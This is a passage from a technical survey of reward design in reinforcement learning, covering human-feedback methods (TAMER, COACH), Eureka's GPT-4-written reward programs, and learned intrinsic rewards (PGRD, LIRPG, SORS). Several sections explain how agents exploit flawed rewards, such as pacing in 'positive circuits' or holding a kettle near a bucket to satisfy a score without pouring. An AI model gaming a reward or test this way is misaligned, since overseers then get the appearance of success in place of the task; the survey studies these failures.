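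Nine people trained agents to play Tetris by giving them feedback, and nineteen did the same for Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. An earlier method that learned without a trainer cleared about five lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. But methods without a trainer did far better given enough games. A genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

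The advantage was smaller in Mountain Car. Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. When they tuned Sarsa to perform well over 20 episodes, it caught up with the average TAMER agent after five episodes. Agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than Sarsa. A person's feedback therefore helps most at the start, and a coded reward can take the agent further. Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), describes two ways of combining them that consistently did better than either alone.

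### Why adding up approval creates loops

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would treat the trainer's signals as rewards and maximise their discounted sum. This can go wrong even if the trainer judges every action correctly. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) attribute the problem to human trainers' tendency to give more positive feedback than negative.

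Take a trainer in the corridor who gives 1 for every "right" and −0.5 for every "left". A TAMER agent learns to go right everywhere. An agent that adds up future signals with a discount factor of 0.9 does not. In state 5, "right" pays 1 and ends the episode, and with it the supply of approval. If the agent steps back to state 4 and returns, over and over, it collects

$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.9 \times 1}{1 - 0.9^2} = 2.11.$$

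The agent therefore never leaves the loop. To prevent this, the trainer would have to make the penalty for "left" larger than 0.71, but has no easy way of knowing that. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits".

One remedy is to give future rewards less weight. In this example, any discount factor below about 0.82 makes leaving the better choice. Researchers who trained agents on human feedback had often chosen discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas those using coded rewards rarely go below 0.9. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern and explain why it helps. But a short-sighted agent needs feedback on each decision and cannot work out a route from approval given only at the goal.

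The other remedy is to remove the end of the episode. If the agent returns to state 1 after leaving the corridor and the trainer keeps giving feedback, going right forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, well above the 2.11 for pacing. On tasks set up this way, Knox and Stone successfully trained agents that planned far ahead using a learned model of the trainer's signals. These agents recalculated the value of every state as they learned. When the agents updated mostly the states near their current position, as they might have to in a large environment, generous feedback caused problems again.

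### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER predicts a trainer's feedback from only the state and the action. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the learner's behaviour affects the feedback.

They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels such as praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock. The dog followed a script. For the first two episodes, it either walked straight through the green cells ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright") or took the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third episode, every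 dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that episode and the sign that MacGlashan and colleagues' model of feedback, explained below, predicts.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | about zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | negative |

People who had seen the dog do worse approved of the same step that the rest disapproved of. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

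MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behavior. In their study, taking a detour was an improvement for a dog that had been behaving badly, no change for one that had been doing alright, and a step back for one that had been doing well. If feedback equaled the advantage, participants would have neither rewarded nor punished the second dog, but they punished it. The study is therefore better evidence that feedback depends on the learner than that it equals the advantage.

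Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's signal $f$ directly to change the policy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

COACH's update is REINFORCE with the trainer's signal in place of the return. If the signal equals the advantage on average, the average update is the usual policy gradient, and the learner converges to a policy that no small change can improve. ExpAdaRD's teacher also takes the learner's policy into account, but it needs exact access to that policy and must know the task's solution, whereas a COACH trainer only estimates the policy by watching the learner.

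Advantages shrink as the learner improves. Suppose a learner in the corridor already goes right everywhere except in state 3, where it goes right with probability $p$. The advantage of "right" there is 5.11 when $p$ is 0.1, 1.29 when it is 0.5, and 0.17 when it is 0.9. A trainer whose feedback shrinks with the advantage can gradually stop giving it, and the learner keeps what it has learned because its behavior doesn't change when it gets no feedback.

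Exact advantages would also be safe to add up, because on average they equal the original reward plus potential-based shaping with $\Phi = V^\pi$. As long as the trainer keeps comparing the agent with the same policy, these signals can't create a loop. The generous trainer in the corridor goes wrong by still giving a reward of 1 for "right" once the agent always goes right, when the advantage is 0. Praise for a bad dog's detour causes a similar problem if an algorithm stores it as a permanent reward, because the dog is then still rewarded for the detour after it could do better.

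MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. It learned five behaviours, including following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the other two, which the trainer had built up from parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned.

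In a further test, a reward caused TAMER to forget the behavior it was meant to reinforce. The trainer first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove off. TAMER had treated the small reward as a correction to its high prediction for staying, and lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. In COACH, any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely.

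These robot results are qualitative, and the trainer was a co-author of the paper who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. The convergence result also has limits. In practice, COACH spreads each signal over a series of earlier actions. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can then settle on poor behaviour, whether the trainer's signals represent rewards, correct actions or advantages, and proves that a modified version, which works episode by episode, converges for all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks.

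### Reward programs written by a language model

Nobody can watch the millions of steps that a simulated robot may need to learn. A language model can instead write the reward as a program that runs without supervision. Early systems, L2R and Text2Reward, relied on task-specific templates, worked examples and human feedback, according to *R^2E* (2026). *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removed most of that preparation.

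Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the reward can measure, such as an object's position or a joint's speed. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward programs. Eureka trains a new agent on each with PPO and grades the resulting policy with a task score $F$, such as the distance run or whether a door is open. It then shows GPT-4 the program that scored highest and a text summary of how the score and each part of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 writes 16 new programs based on that one, and the cycle repeats.

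The summary helps because $F$ alone doesn't indicate which part of a program is at fault. Eureka's standard instructions tell GPT-4 to rewrite the whole reward if the success rate stays near zero, to rescale or replace a part whose value hardly changes, and to scale down any part that is much larger than the others. In one example, where a robot hand had to turn an object, GPT-4 first rewarded a small difference between the object's orientation and the target. It later made this term steeper, changed the formula for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a penalty for spinning too fast.

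Eureka trains an agent on every candidate reward, whereas ExpRD and ExpAdaRD predict a reward's usefulness with a formula. This is feasible because GPT-4 proposes only a few plausible programs and the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors at up to a thousand times the usual speed. It still takes a lot of computation. Each search has five rounds of 16 programs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for as many as 400 training runs. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors.

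### How Eureka compared with human-written rewards

The benchmark had 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot. Nine tasks, such as making a humanoid run or a quadcopter hover, came with Isaac Gym. The other 20 required a pair of robot hands to do things like catch an object, open a bottle or stack blocks. For comparison, Ma and colleagues used the reward functions written by the researchers who built the tasks. They retrained five agents on each final reward.

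The Eureka paper reports that its method outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks. This figure appears to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The reported average improvement of 52% uses a scale on which 0 is the result of training directly on $F$ and 1 is the result of the human reward. A few tasks had extreme results, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This stops a few very high scores from dominating the average, but it also counts any score below 0 as 0, however bad it was.

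Each side had an advantage in the comparison. PPO's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, while Eureka could try hundreds of programs and choose among them with the same score that decided the comparison. The people who wrote the benchmark rewards may also have tried many versions, but nobody recorded how many or gave them the same budget. The result shows that the automated search can produce rewards at least as good as those in published benchmarks, but not that GPT-4 was better at writing a reward in one attempt. Its first attempts were on average worse than the human rewards.

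Eureka got better results from two rounds of 16 reward programs than from 32 programs written in a single round. When GPT-4 saw only the task score and not the values of the reward's parts, the average result on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 also lowered performance, though Eureka still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most of these tasks.

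On several hand tasks, Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from the human-written reward and got better results than with either that reward or Eureka alone. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated hand that spins a pen, also needed help from a person. The researchers first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions, then trained it further on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin, using the same reward program in both stages. An agent trained on the spin from the beginning could not complete a single cycle.

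### The score that picks the winner

$F$ serves as the original reward. For the hand tasks it is a test of success, which is too sparse to learn from easily but good enough to grade a finished policy. The designer must already have such a score, and the search will optimize it even if it is flawed.

A score can fail to measure whether an agent has done the task. In the kettle task, two hands are supposed to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the score depends only on whether the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. An agent that holds the kettle there without pouring gets full marks, so a reward that teaches pouring would have no advantage over one that teaches the hands to hold the kettle in place.

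Even when $F$ is right, Eureka has no counterpart to ExpRD's invariance constraints. A winning program may let an agent gain reward by repeating a loop of actions that the agent did not find during its training. Selection by $F$ shows that one learning algorithm, with particular settings and a given amount of training, learned a good policy. An agent that trains for longer or learns in a different way might find the loop. People who tune rewards by trial and error run a similar risk of fitting them to one learner.

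When no suitable score exists, a person can give feedback instead. Ma and colleagues tried this with the running humanoid, whose score measures only forward progress. GPT-4 wrote one reward program at a time, and a person watched the result and said in everyday language what to change. The researchers then showed 20 students paired videos of this agent and the agent from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, although it ran somewhat more slowly. Its gait looked safer and more stable, which the score did not measure.

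This was one task with a small group of judges. Replacing $F$ also rules out the automatic search, since a person has to watch the agent after every round and cannot compare hundreds of policies. Text2Reward and REvolve also depend on human feedback, according to *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), which contrasts them with Eureka's extensive search.

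### Newer ways to search

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a stronger one may need fewer attempts to write a good reward. Eureka shows GPT-4 only the best program from the previous round, so the model can't return to an earlier idea that was promising but unfinished. *RF-Agent* (2026) instead organises the search as a tree of reward programs. It sometimes prompts the language model to write a new form of reward and sometimes only to adjust the weights of an existing one. Like Eureka, it gives the model training statistics and prompts it for a program with a higher task score.

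*R^2E* replaces Eureka's 16 interchangeable requests with requests for different specialised roles, which work in parallel, to keep the proposals varied without losing what already works. *EvoNav* (2026) applies evolutionary search to robot navigation. It begins with a simple program that has a large bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a term for the distance to the goal. The language model then modifies single programs, combines the strengths of several, or starts afresh. In the first stage, correlation scores for the candidates guide these changes, so the designer still has to provide a standard to compare the candidates with.

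*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* instead divides a long task into short, simple subtasks. The paper argues that a single program for a whole task tends to become complicated, which is why earlier methods needed so much search or human help. Smaller programs should be easier to get right, but rewards for subtasks can create loops, as the hand-set subgoals did in ROOM.

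### Changing the reward during training

Eureka revises its reward only between training runs and trains a new agent from scratch with each reward program. This avoids the instability that a changing reward can cause, but it discards what earlier agents learned. Unlike COACH trainers and ExpAdaRD, Eureka also cannot adapt the reward to the learner's current stage within a run.

A general-purpose model can guide an agent more safely during a single run by supplying potentials. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can estimate from a picture how promising a situation is. The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* turns these estimates into potentials, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem allows it to revise them during training.

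A language model's mistakes have different effects when its ratings are used as a potential than they do in Eureka. If the model rates a dead end highly and the agent receives that rating as a plain bonus, the agent may learn to stay near the dead end. Using the same rating as a potential may slow learning, but it does not change the best policy.

Potentials protect against loops only when they are added to an original reward, because on their own they don't favour any behaviour in the long run. A designer who uses a vision-language model to supply potentials must therefore still provide a signal of success, even if it is sparse. Human approval can define a task without another reward, but it lacks the same protection against loops.

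## Rewards an agent learns from its own task results

An agent without a teacher still gets information about its task from the original rewards it earns. Most agents use these rewards only to improve their policies, but an agent can also use them to improve the reward it trains its policy on.

An agent sometimes does better when it trains on a reward other than the one that correctly states its task. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced a framework that explains when this helps. Singh, Lewis and colleagues developed it further and tested it in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

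### The optimal reward problem

An ideal agent can do no better than to maximise the original reward. Real agents have limited time, plan only a few steps ahead or cannot see everything that matters, and a different reward can partly make up for these limits. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward with which a particular agent does best by the original standard:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim A(R),\,M}\left[F(h)\right].$$

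Here $A(R)$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm, when it trains on reward $R$. The environment $M$ is drawn from some set, $h$ is everything that happens during the agent's lifetime in $M$, and $F(h)$ is the agent's score on the original task. The candidate rewards in $\mathcal{R}$ include the original reward, so the best candidate does at least as well.

This goal differs from invariance. The optimal reward may change the best policy, as long as this agent scores higher with it.

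Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid, where walls make each row a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm only when they are in the same cell. It counts what has followed each action, treats the counts as a model of the world, and always takes the action that looks best under this model.

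The candidate rewards had two parts. The first rewarded eating, as the original reward did. The second was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This part is 0 if the bird repeats an action immediately and 0.9 if it last took that action there ten steps ago.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, repeated the test with longer lifetimes of 200,000 steps. They added a bird that doesn't have the limitation, because it keeps track of the corridor ends it has already checked. The results of both experiments are averages over 200 runs.

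| Bird | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms in 10,000 steps (Singh and colleagues) | Worms per step (Sorg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0000086 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
| Tracks where it has looked | – | – | – | 0.1153 |

With the original reward, the bird ate about one worm in its lifetime and did far worse than a bird acting at random. The bird gets stuck because its model predicts food wherever the bird has found food before. The best reward found gives up to almost seven times as much for a neglected action as for eating, which makes the bird search the corridors systematically. In the longer runs, it ate about 65% as many worms as the bird without the limitation.

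Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping could not have helped here. The invariance theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including the wrong ones in the bird's model. A bird that plans fully with this model would therefore choose the same actions with or without the shaping, and would still get stuck.

Sorg and colleagues also tested birds that could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. At intermediate planning depths, the best reward improved on the original, and in some cases it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning. The best reward made no difference to a bird that did not plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which is enough to reach any worm. They conjecture that, in general, the benefit of a separate reward shrinks as agents become less limited.

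A lifetime can also be too short for an agent to learn the task from the original reward. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, a Q-learner lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of its life. To get the food, the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step. The best reward penalised opening a box less than other hungry states (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so the agent practised opening boxes before they contained food. Some other rewards made agents open boxes more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

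Singh and colleagues found this reward by trying 54,000 candidates. Testing each one in 200 lifetimes of 20,000 steps takes 216 billion simulated steps in total, and they also varied the agent's learning and exploration rates. An agent with only one lifetime needs another method.

### Improving the reward within one lifetime

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed such a method for agents that plan. They called it PGRD, short for "Policy Gradient for Reward Design". The agent has a model $T$ of its environment and a reward $R_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It computes the value of each action by looking $d$ steps beyond the next move:

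$$Q_d(s,a) = R_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_b Q_{d-1}(s',b), \qquad Q_0 = R_\theta.$$

A softmax turns these values into action probabilities. Changing a reward parameter changes the plan and therefore the behaviour, so the agent can treat the reward parameters as its policy parameters.

The gradient of the original return with respect to $\theta$ then has two factors. One is the effect of the action probabilities on the original return, which ordinary policy-gradient methods already estimate. The other is the effect of the reward on the action probabilities, which depends on the derivatives of the planned values:

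$$\nabla_\theta Q_d(s,a) = \nabla_\theta R_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\nabla_\theta Q_{d-1}(s',b^*).$$

Here $b^*$ is the best action in $s'$ according to the plan. The agent can compute this while it plans, because the two recursions have the same form. After each step, it multiplies the original reward it received by a fading sum of the gradients for its recent choices, and adjusts the reward parameters in the direction of the result.

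An agent in state 3 of the corridor that plans with $d=1$ counts only the rewards for its next two moves, so its plan does not reach the exit reward. If its reward function also has a small bonus $x$ for "right" in state 4, the planned value of "right" in state 3 is $0.9x$, while that of "left" is 0. If the agent goes right and soon reaches the exit, the original reward of 10 leads it to increase $x$, which makes it more likely to go right next time.

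A bonus of 5 works well for this agent. In state 5 it compares 10 for leaving with $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ for stepping back, so it leaves. An agent that plans without limit would move back and forth between states 4 and 5 forever, because from state 4 the loop is worth 26.3 and leaving is worth only 14. A reward that suits a limited agent can therefore fail for a more capable one.

Sorg and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, PGRD's reward parameters converge if the model is fixed and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The parameters typically converge to a local optimum of the original return, so a better reward may exist. Sorg and colleagues also show that a reward with a separate value for every observation and action can compensate for any error in the model, because its values can be set to produce any policy the agent could otherwise represent.

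They tested PGRD on the bird's grid, where one move in ten now went astray. When the bird could see the worm, adapting the reward improved its results at every planning depth below six. It brought no gain at depth six, which was enough to plan a route to any worm. In a second test, the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors. The bird still learned to act optimally but took more than ten times as long, and a bird that ignored the model learned fastest.

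When the bird could not see distant worms, planning with the original reward did more harm than good, but planning helped once the bird also adapted its reward. PGRD also did better with planning than without it on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a certain height.

### Learning a reward for a policy that is also learning

PGRD's agent plans its actions afresh from the current reward instead of storing a learned policy. In most reinforcement learning, the reward affects behaviour only gradually, through updates to the policy. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced LIRPG ("Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient"), which extends PGRD's approach to agents that learn this way.

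The agent has a policy with parameters $\theta$ and an intrinsic reward $R_\eta(s,a)$ with parameters $\eta$. After an episode, let $\bar G_t$ be the original return from step $t$ onwards, and let $G^\eta_t$ be the corresponding sum of intrinsic rewards. The inner step is an ordinary REINFORCE update on a weighted sum of the two:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\sum_t\left[\bar G_t + \lambda G^\eta_t\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

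The outer step adjusts $\eta$ to increase $J(\theta')$, the original return of the updated policy. $J$ excludes intrinsic rewards because the agent could otherwise increase $J$ just by giving itself larger ones.

The intrinsic reward affects $J$ only by changing the policy update, so the chain rule splits the outer gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \nabla_{\theta'}J \;\cdot\; \nabla_\eta\theta'.$$

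The first factor is the policy gradient of the original return at the new parameters. A fresh episode would give the best estimate, but LIRPG saves time by reusing the old one and correcting for the change in the policy:

$$\nabla_{\theta'}J \approx \sum_t \bar G_t\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The second factor comes from differentiating the inner step. The old policy and the original return do not depend on $\eta$, so only the intrinsic part remains:

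$$\nabla_\eta\theta' = \alpha\lambda\sum_t\;\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta R_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The agent multiplies the factors and adds $\beta\,\nabla_\eta J$ to $\eta$, where $\beta$ is a second learning rate. An intrinsic reward increases if it would have moved the policy in the same direction as the original return did.

Suppose an agent starts in state 3 of the corridor, is equally likely to go left or right in every state, and happens to walk straight to the exit. Its original returns are 8.1 in state 3, 9 in state 4 and 10 in state 5. With a separate intrinsic reward for each action in each state, $\lambda = 1$ and a very small $\alpha$, the outer gradient is as follows.

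| Intrinsic reward for "right" in | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer gradient, divided by $\alpha$ | 4.05 | 8.15 | 12.33 |

All three rewards increase, so the agent gets an immediate reward for going right the next time it visits state 3. The reward in state 5 increases most because it also counts towards the returns of the two earlier moves. ExpRD would add no reward for "right" in state 5, since that move already gives a reward of 10. LIRPG only estimates how one policy update will affect the original return, and does not score how soon the right action starts to look better.

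Like LIRPG, ExpAdaRD derives its criterion by differentiating a single policy update. But ExpAdaRD's teacher uses the known advantages of a target policy, while LIRPG uses returns the agent has earned. This difference matters most at the start of training.

### No original reward, no outer gradient

Every term in the first factor contains $\bar G_t$. If an episode brings no original reward, all the $\bar G_t$ are zero, and so is the whole outer gradient:

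$$\bar G_t = 0 \;\text{ for all } t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_{\theta'}J = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\eta J = 0.$$

The intrinsic reward then stays at the random values LIRPG gave it at the start, and the inner step continues to train the policy on them. The agent may therefore arbitrarily learn to prefer some parts of its environment, which could take it nearer to the goal or further away.

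In practice, Zheng and colleagues use actor–critic methods, in which a neural network helps estimate the original return. Errors in this network can make the outer gradient non-zero before the agent has found a reward, but this gradient contains no information about the task.

As well as non-zero returns, the agent needs some episodes to go better than others. If every episode has the same original return from each step, the outer gradient averages out to zero (apart from the small change in policy between the two steps).

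The same problem can prevent LIRPG from correcting a bad intrinsic reward. If the intrinsic reward for "right" in state 4 became too large, the agent might start to pace between states 4 and 5. As long as the agent still left the corridor in some episodes, the outer step could use the lower returns to reduce that reward. If the agent stopped leaving altogether, the original return would be zero in every episode, and the outer step could no longer correct the reward.

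### Results on games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games with A2C, an actor–critic method then in common use as a standard. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, in five runs per game. LIRPG scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. On 13 games, it also did better than an agent that received a small constant bonus for every step it survived.

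The comparison favoured LIRPG somewhat. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ and four values of another setting and reported the best of the 24 combinations, but they ran plain A2C with its default settings. They also chose games that A2C could play well but learned slowly, so the agents did receive original rewards.

In the second test, five simulated robots learned to move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The original reward was available at every step, but in this test the robots received the accumulated reward every 20 steps. LIRPG ran on top of PPO for a million steps, in ten runs per robot, with the same settings for every robot. It clearly improved on plain PPO for four of the robots and did worse on the fifth, the four-legged Ant.

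Zheng and colleagues also trained the robots' policies on the intrinsic reward alone, using the original reward only in the outer step. Results were similar for three robots, worse for the one-legged Hopper and better for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The intrinsic reward had therefore captured much of the task. Dropping the original reward may have mattered little because Zheng and colleagues had already multiplied it by 0.01 in these tests.

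A delay of 20 steps makes it hard to tell which actions earned a reward, but the agent never has to search for rewards. These results therefore show that a learned reward can help assign credit, but they provide little evidence about tasks in which an agent might act for thousands of steps before receiving any reward.

### What it costs to differentiate through learning

At first sight the second factor looks impossibly large. It has one entry for every pair of a policy parameter and a reward parameter. The Atari networks have about 1.7 million parameters each, so the full table would have nearly three trillion entries. Fortunately, the agent needs only its product with the first factor. For each step of the episode, it can work out a single number,

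$$c_t = \nabla_{\theta'}J \cdot \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and the outer gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\eta J = \alpha\lambda\sum_t c_t\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta R_\eta(s_i,a_i).$$

This is a weighted sum of ordinary gradients of the reward network, which standard software computes efficiently. LIRPG also adds two networks to the two that A2C or PPO already has, one for the intrinsic reward and one to estimate the original return. A rough guess is that each training update takes two or three times as much computation, but no extra environment steps. Zheng and colleagues give no running times to check this against.

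LIRPG keeps computation and memory use low by looking only one policy update ahead. To judge a reward by its effect after $k$ updates, the agent would have to store the data from all $k$ updates and backpropagate through each. Memory use would then grow in proportion to $k$, unless the agent recomputed the intermediate results. The gradient would also include second derivatives of the policy, because a change in one update alters the starting point of the next.

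A reward that makes an agent explore may bring no benefit until hundreds of updates later. LIRPG's outer step doesn't count that benefit because it looks only one update ahead.

### Learning a reward from rankings

*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called SORS. It stores the agent's past trajectories (the sequences of states and actions it went through) and compares them in pairs, using the original return to decide which is better. SORS then fits a new reward $\hat R$ to rank each pair the same way. This avoids differentiating through learning.

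Let $\hat G(\tau)$ be the return of trajectory $\tau$ under the new reward. SORS turns the returns of two trajectories into a probability that the first is better,

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat G(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat G(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat G(\tau_2)}},$$

and adjusts the reward to make this probability high whenever $\tau_1$ has the higher original return. Other researchers had used the same formula to learn rewards from human judgements, but SORS needs no person because the original reward supplies the ranking. The policy then trains on $\hat R$ alone, with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

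Suppose one trajectory in the corridor goes right from states 3, 4 and 5 and leaves. Another goes right from state 3, left from state 4 and right from state 3 again before time runs out. If the new reward starts at zero everywhere, one update with a learning rate of 1 changes it as follows.

| Action | "Right" in 3 | "Left" in 4 | "Right" in 4 | "Right" in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the new reward | −0.405 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +0.405 |

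In state 4, the new reward for going right is 0.9 higher than for going left, whereas the original gives both moves the same immediate reward. But the new reward also penalises going right from state 3, only because the unsuccessful trajectory contains this move twice. SORS needs many varied comparisons to correct such accidents.

SORS has the same difficulty at the start as LIRPG. Until the agent earns an original reward, all its trajectories tie, so the formula labels one trajectory in each pair as better based only on the order in which SORS drew them. Over many pairs these labels cancel out, and SORS learns a new reward that treats all trajectories as equally good.

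### What a ranking leaves out

Memarian and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, two rewards have the same optimal policies if they rank all trajectories in the same order. An optimal policy in such an environment only has to produce the best trajectory from each state, and a ranking is enough to identify that trajectory.

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another so it can weigh the good against the bad. Suppose a safe route always returns 4, while a risky one returns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky route is better on average, at 5. A new reward could raise the safe route's return to 9 and leave the other two returns unchanged. The three outcomes would still rank in the same order, but the safe route would now have the higher average, so the agent would learn to take it even though it is worse under the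 original reward.

SORS does not penalize this distortion, because its training formula depends only on which return is higher. But ignoring the sizes of the returns also prevents a few unusually large ones from dominating the fit, and the designer need not worry about the scale of the original reward.

The theorem's condition also rules out any reward denser than the original. In the corridor, going right from state 3 returns 0 under the original reward, and so does going right from state 3 and then from state 4. The two sequences must therefore have equal returns under the new reward, which is possible only if going right from state 4 gives a reward of 0. The same argument applies to every move whose original reward is 0.

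The proof uses a weaker condition, which compares only complete trajectories that start in the same state. This condition allows dense rewards, including potential-based shaping. But an agent that has seen only a sample of trajectories cannot be sure that it meets the condition, and Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

They could have used the learned reward as a potential, which would have preserved the original optimal policies. They decided against this because the effect of a potential eventually fades as the agent learns, like the effect of any starting values. Replacing the original reward with the learned one gives the learned reward, including its errors, a lasting influence.

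Memarian and colleagues tested SORS on six simulated robots in MuJoCo, with the original reward again given every 20 steps. They used soft actor–critic (SAC) as the base algorithm and trained each agent for a million steps in five runs. SORS retrained its reward after every 1,000 steps and averaged the outputs of four reward networks to make the reward more stable.

SORS learned faster than plain SAC on all six robots. On all but HalfCheetah, it did about as well as or better than SAC given the original reward at every step, and on Swimmer it ended with a better policy. Memarian and colleagues did not compare SORS with LIRPG, and the two papers used different base algorithms, so their results do not show which method is better.

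### Changes that address particular faults

A designer may already have a shaping reward that helps in some situations and harms in others. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed keeping the reward and learning a weight for it in each situation. The inner step trains the policy on the weighted reward, and the outer step adjusts the weights to raise the original return. In the corridor, a bonus of 2 for "right" in state 2 makes the agent pace back and forth, but a weight of 0.5 reduces the bonus to 1, which is harmless. Learning the weights is easier than inventing a reward from nothing, provided the designer's reward contains something useful.

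Mguni and colleagues used a second agent that learns in which states to add a shaping reward while the first agent learns the task. The second agent can leave most states unchanged and add rewards only where they help. This method avoids differentiating through the first agent's updates, but the second agent must also learn from experience.

To overcome LIRPG's short horizon, Zheng and colleagues in 2020 learned rewards across many lifetimes. Each lifetime starts with an untrained policy and lasts for many episodes, and the outer step evaluates the reward by the original return over the whole lifetime. A reward for exploring can therefore be credited with what the agent discovers much later. This comes close to the optimal reward problem as Singh and colleagues first stated it, but uses gradients instead of exhaustive search. The method suits a designer who will train many agents on related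 tasks, but not an agent that has only one lifetime.

Gupta and colleagues (2023) combined a designer's suggestions with the original reward into a "behaviour alignment reward". An outer optimisation step adjusts the combination based on how much return the policy trained on it earns under the original reward. This step can reduce the influence of suggestions that would lead the agent away from the task.

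How often to revise the reward is an open question here, as it is for ExpAdaRD. LIRPG revises its reward after every policy update and SORS every 1,000 steps, but neither paper derives the best interval from theory. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

Even with learned weights, longer lifetimes or better combinations, the agent also has to find an original reward first. A designer's suggestion may lead it to one, and over many lifetimes a few agents may find one by chance. But an agent can earn the exploration bonus in Devidze's ExploRS before it has found an original reward.

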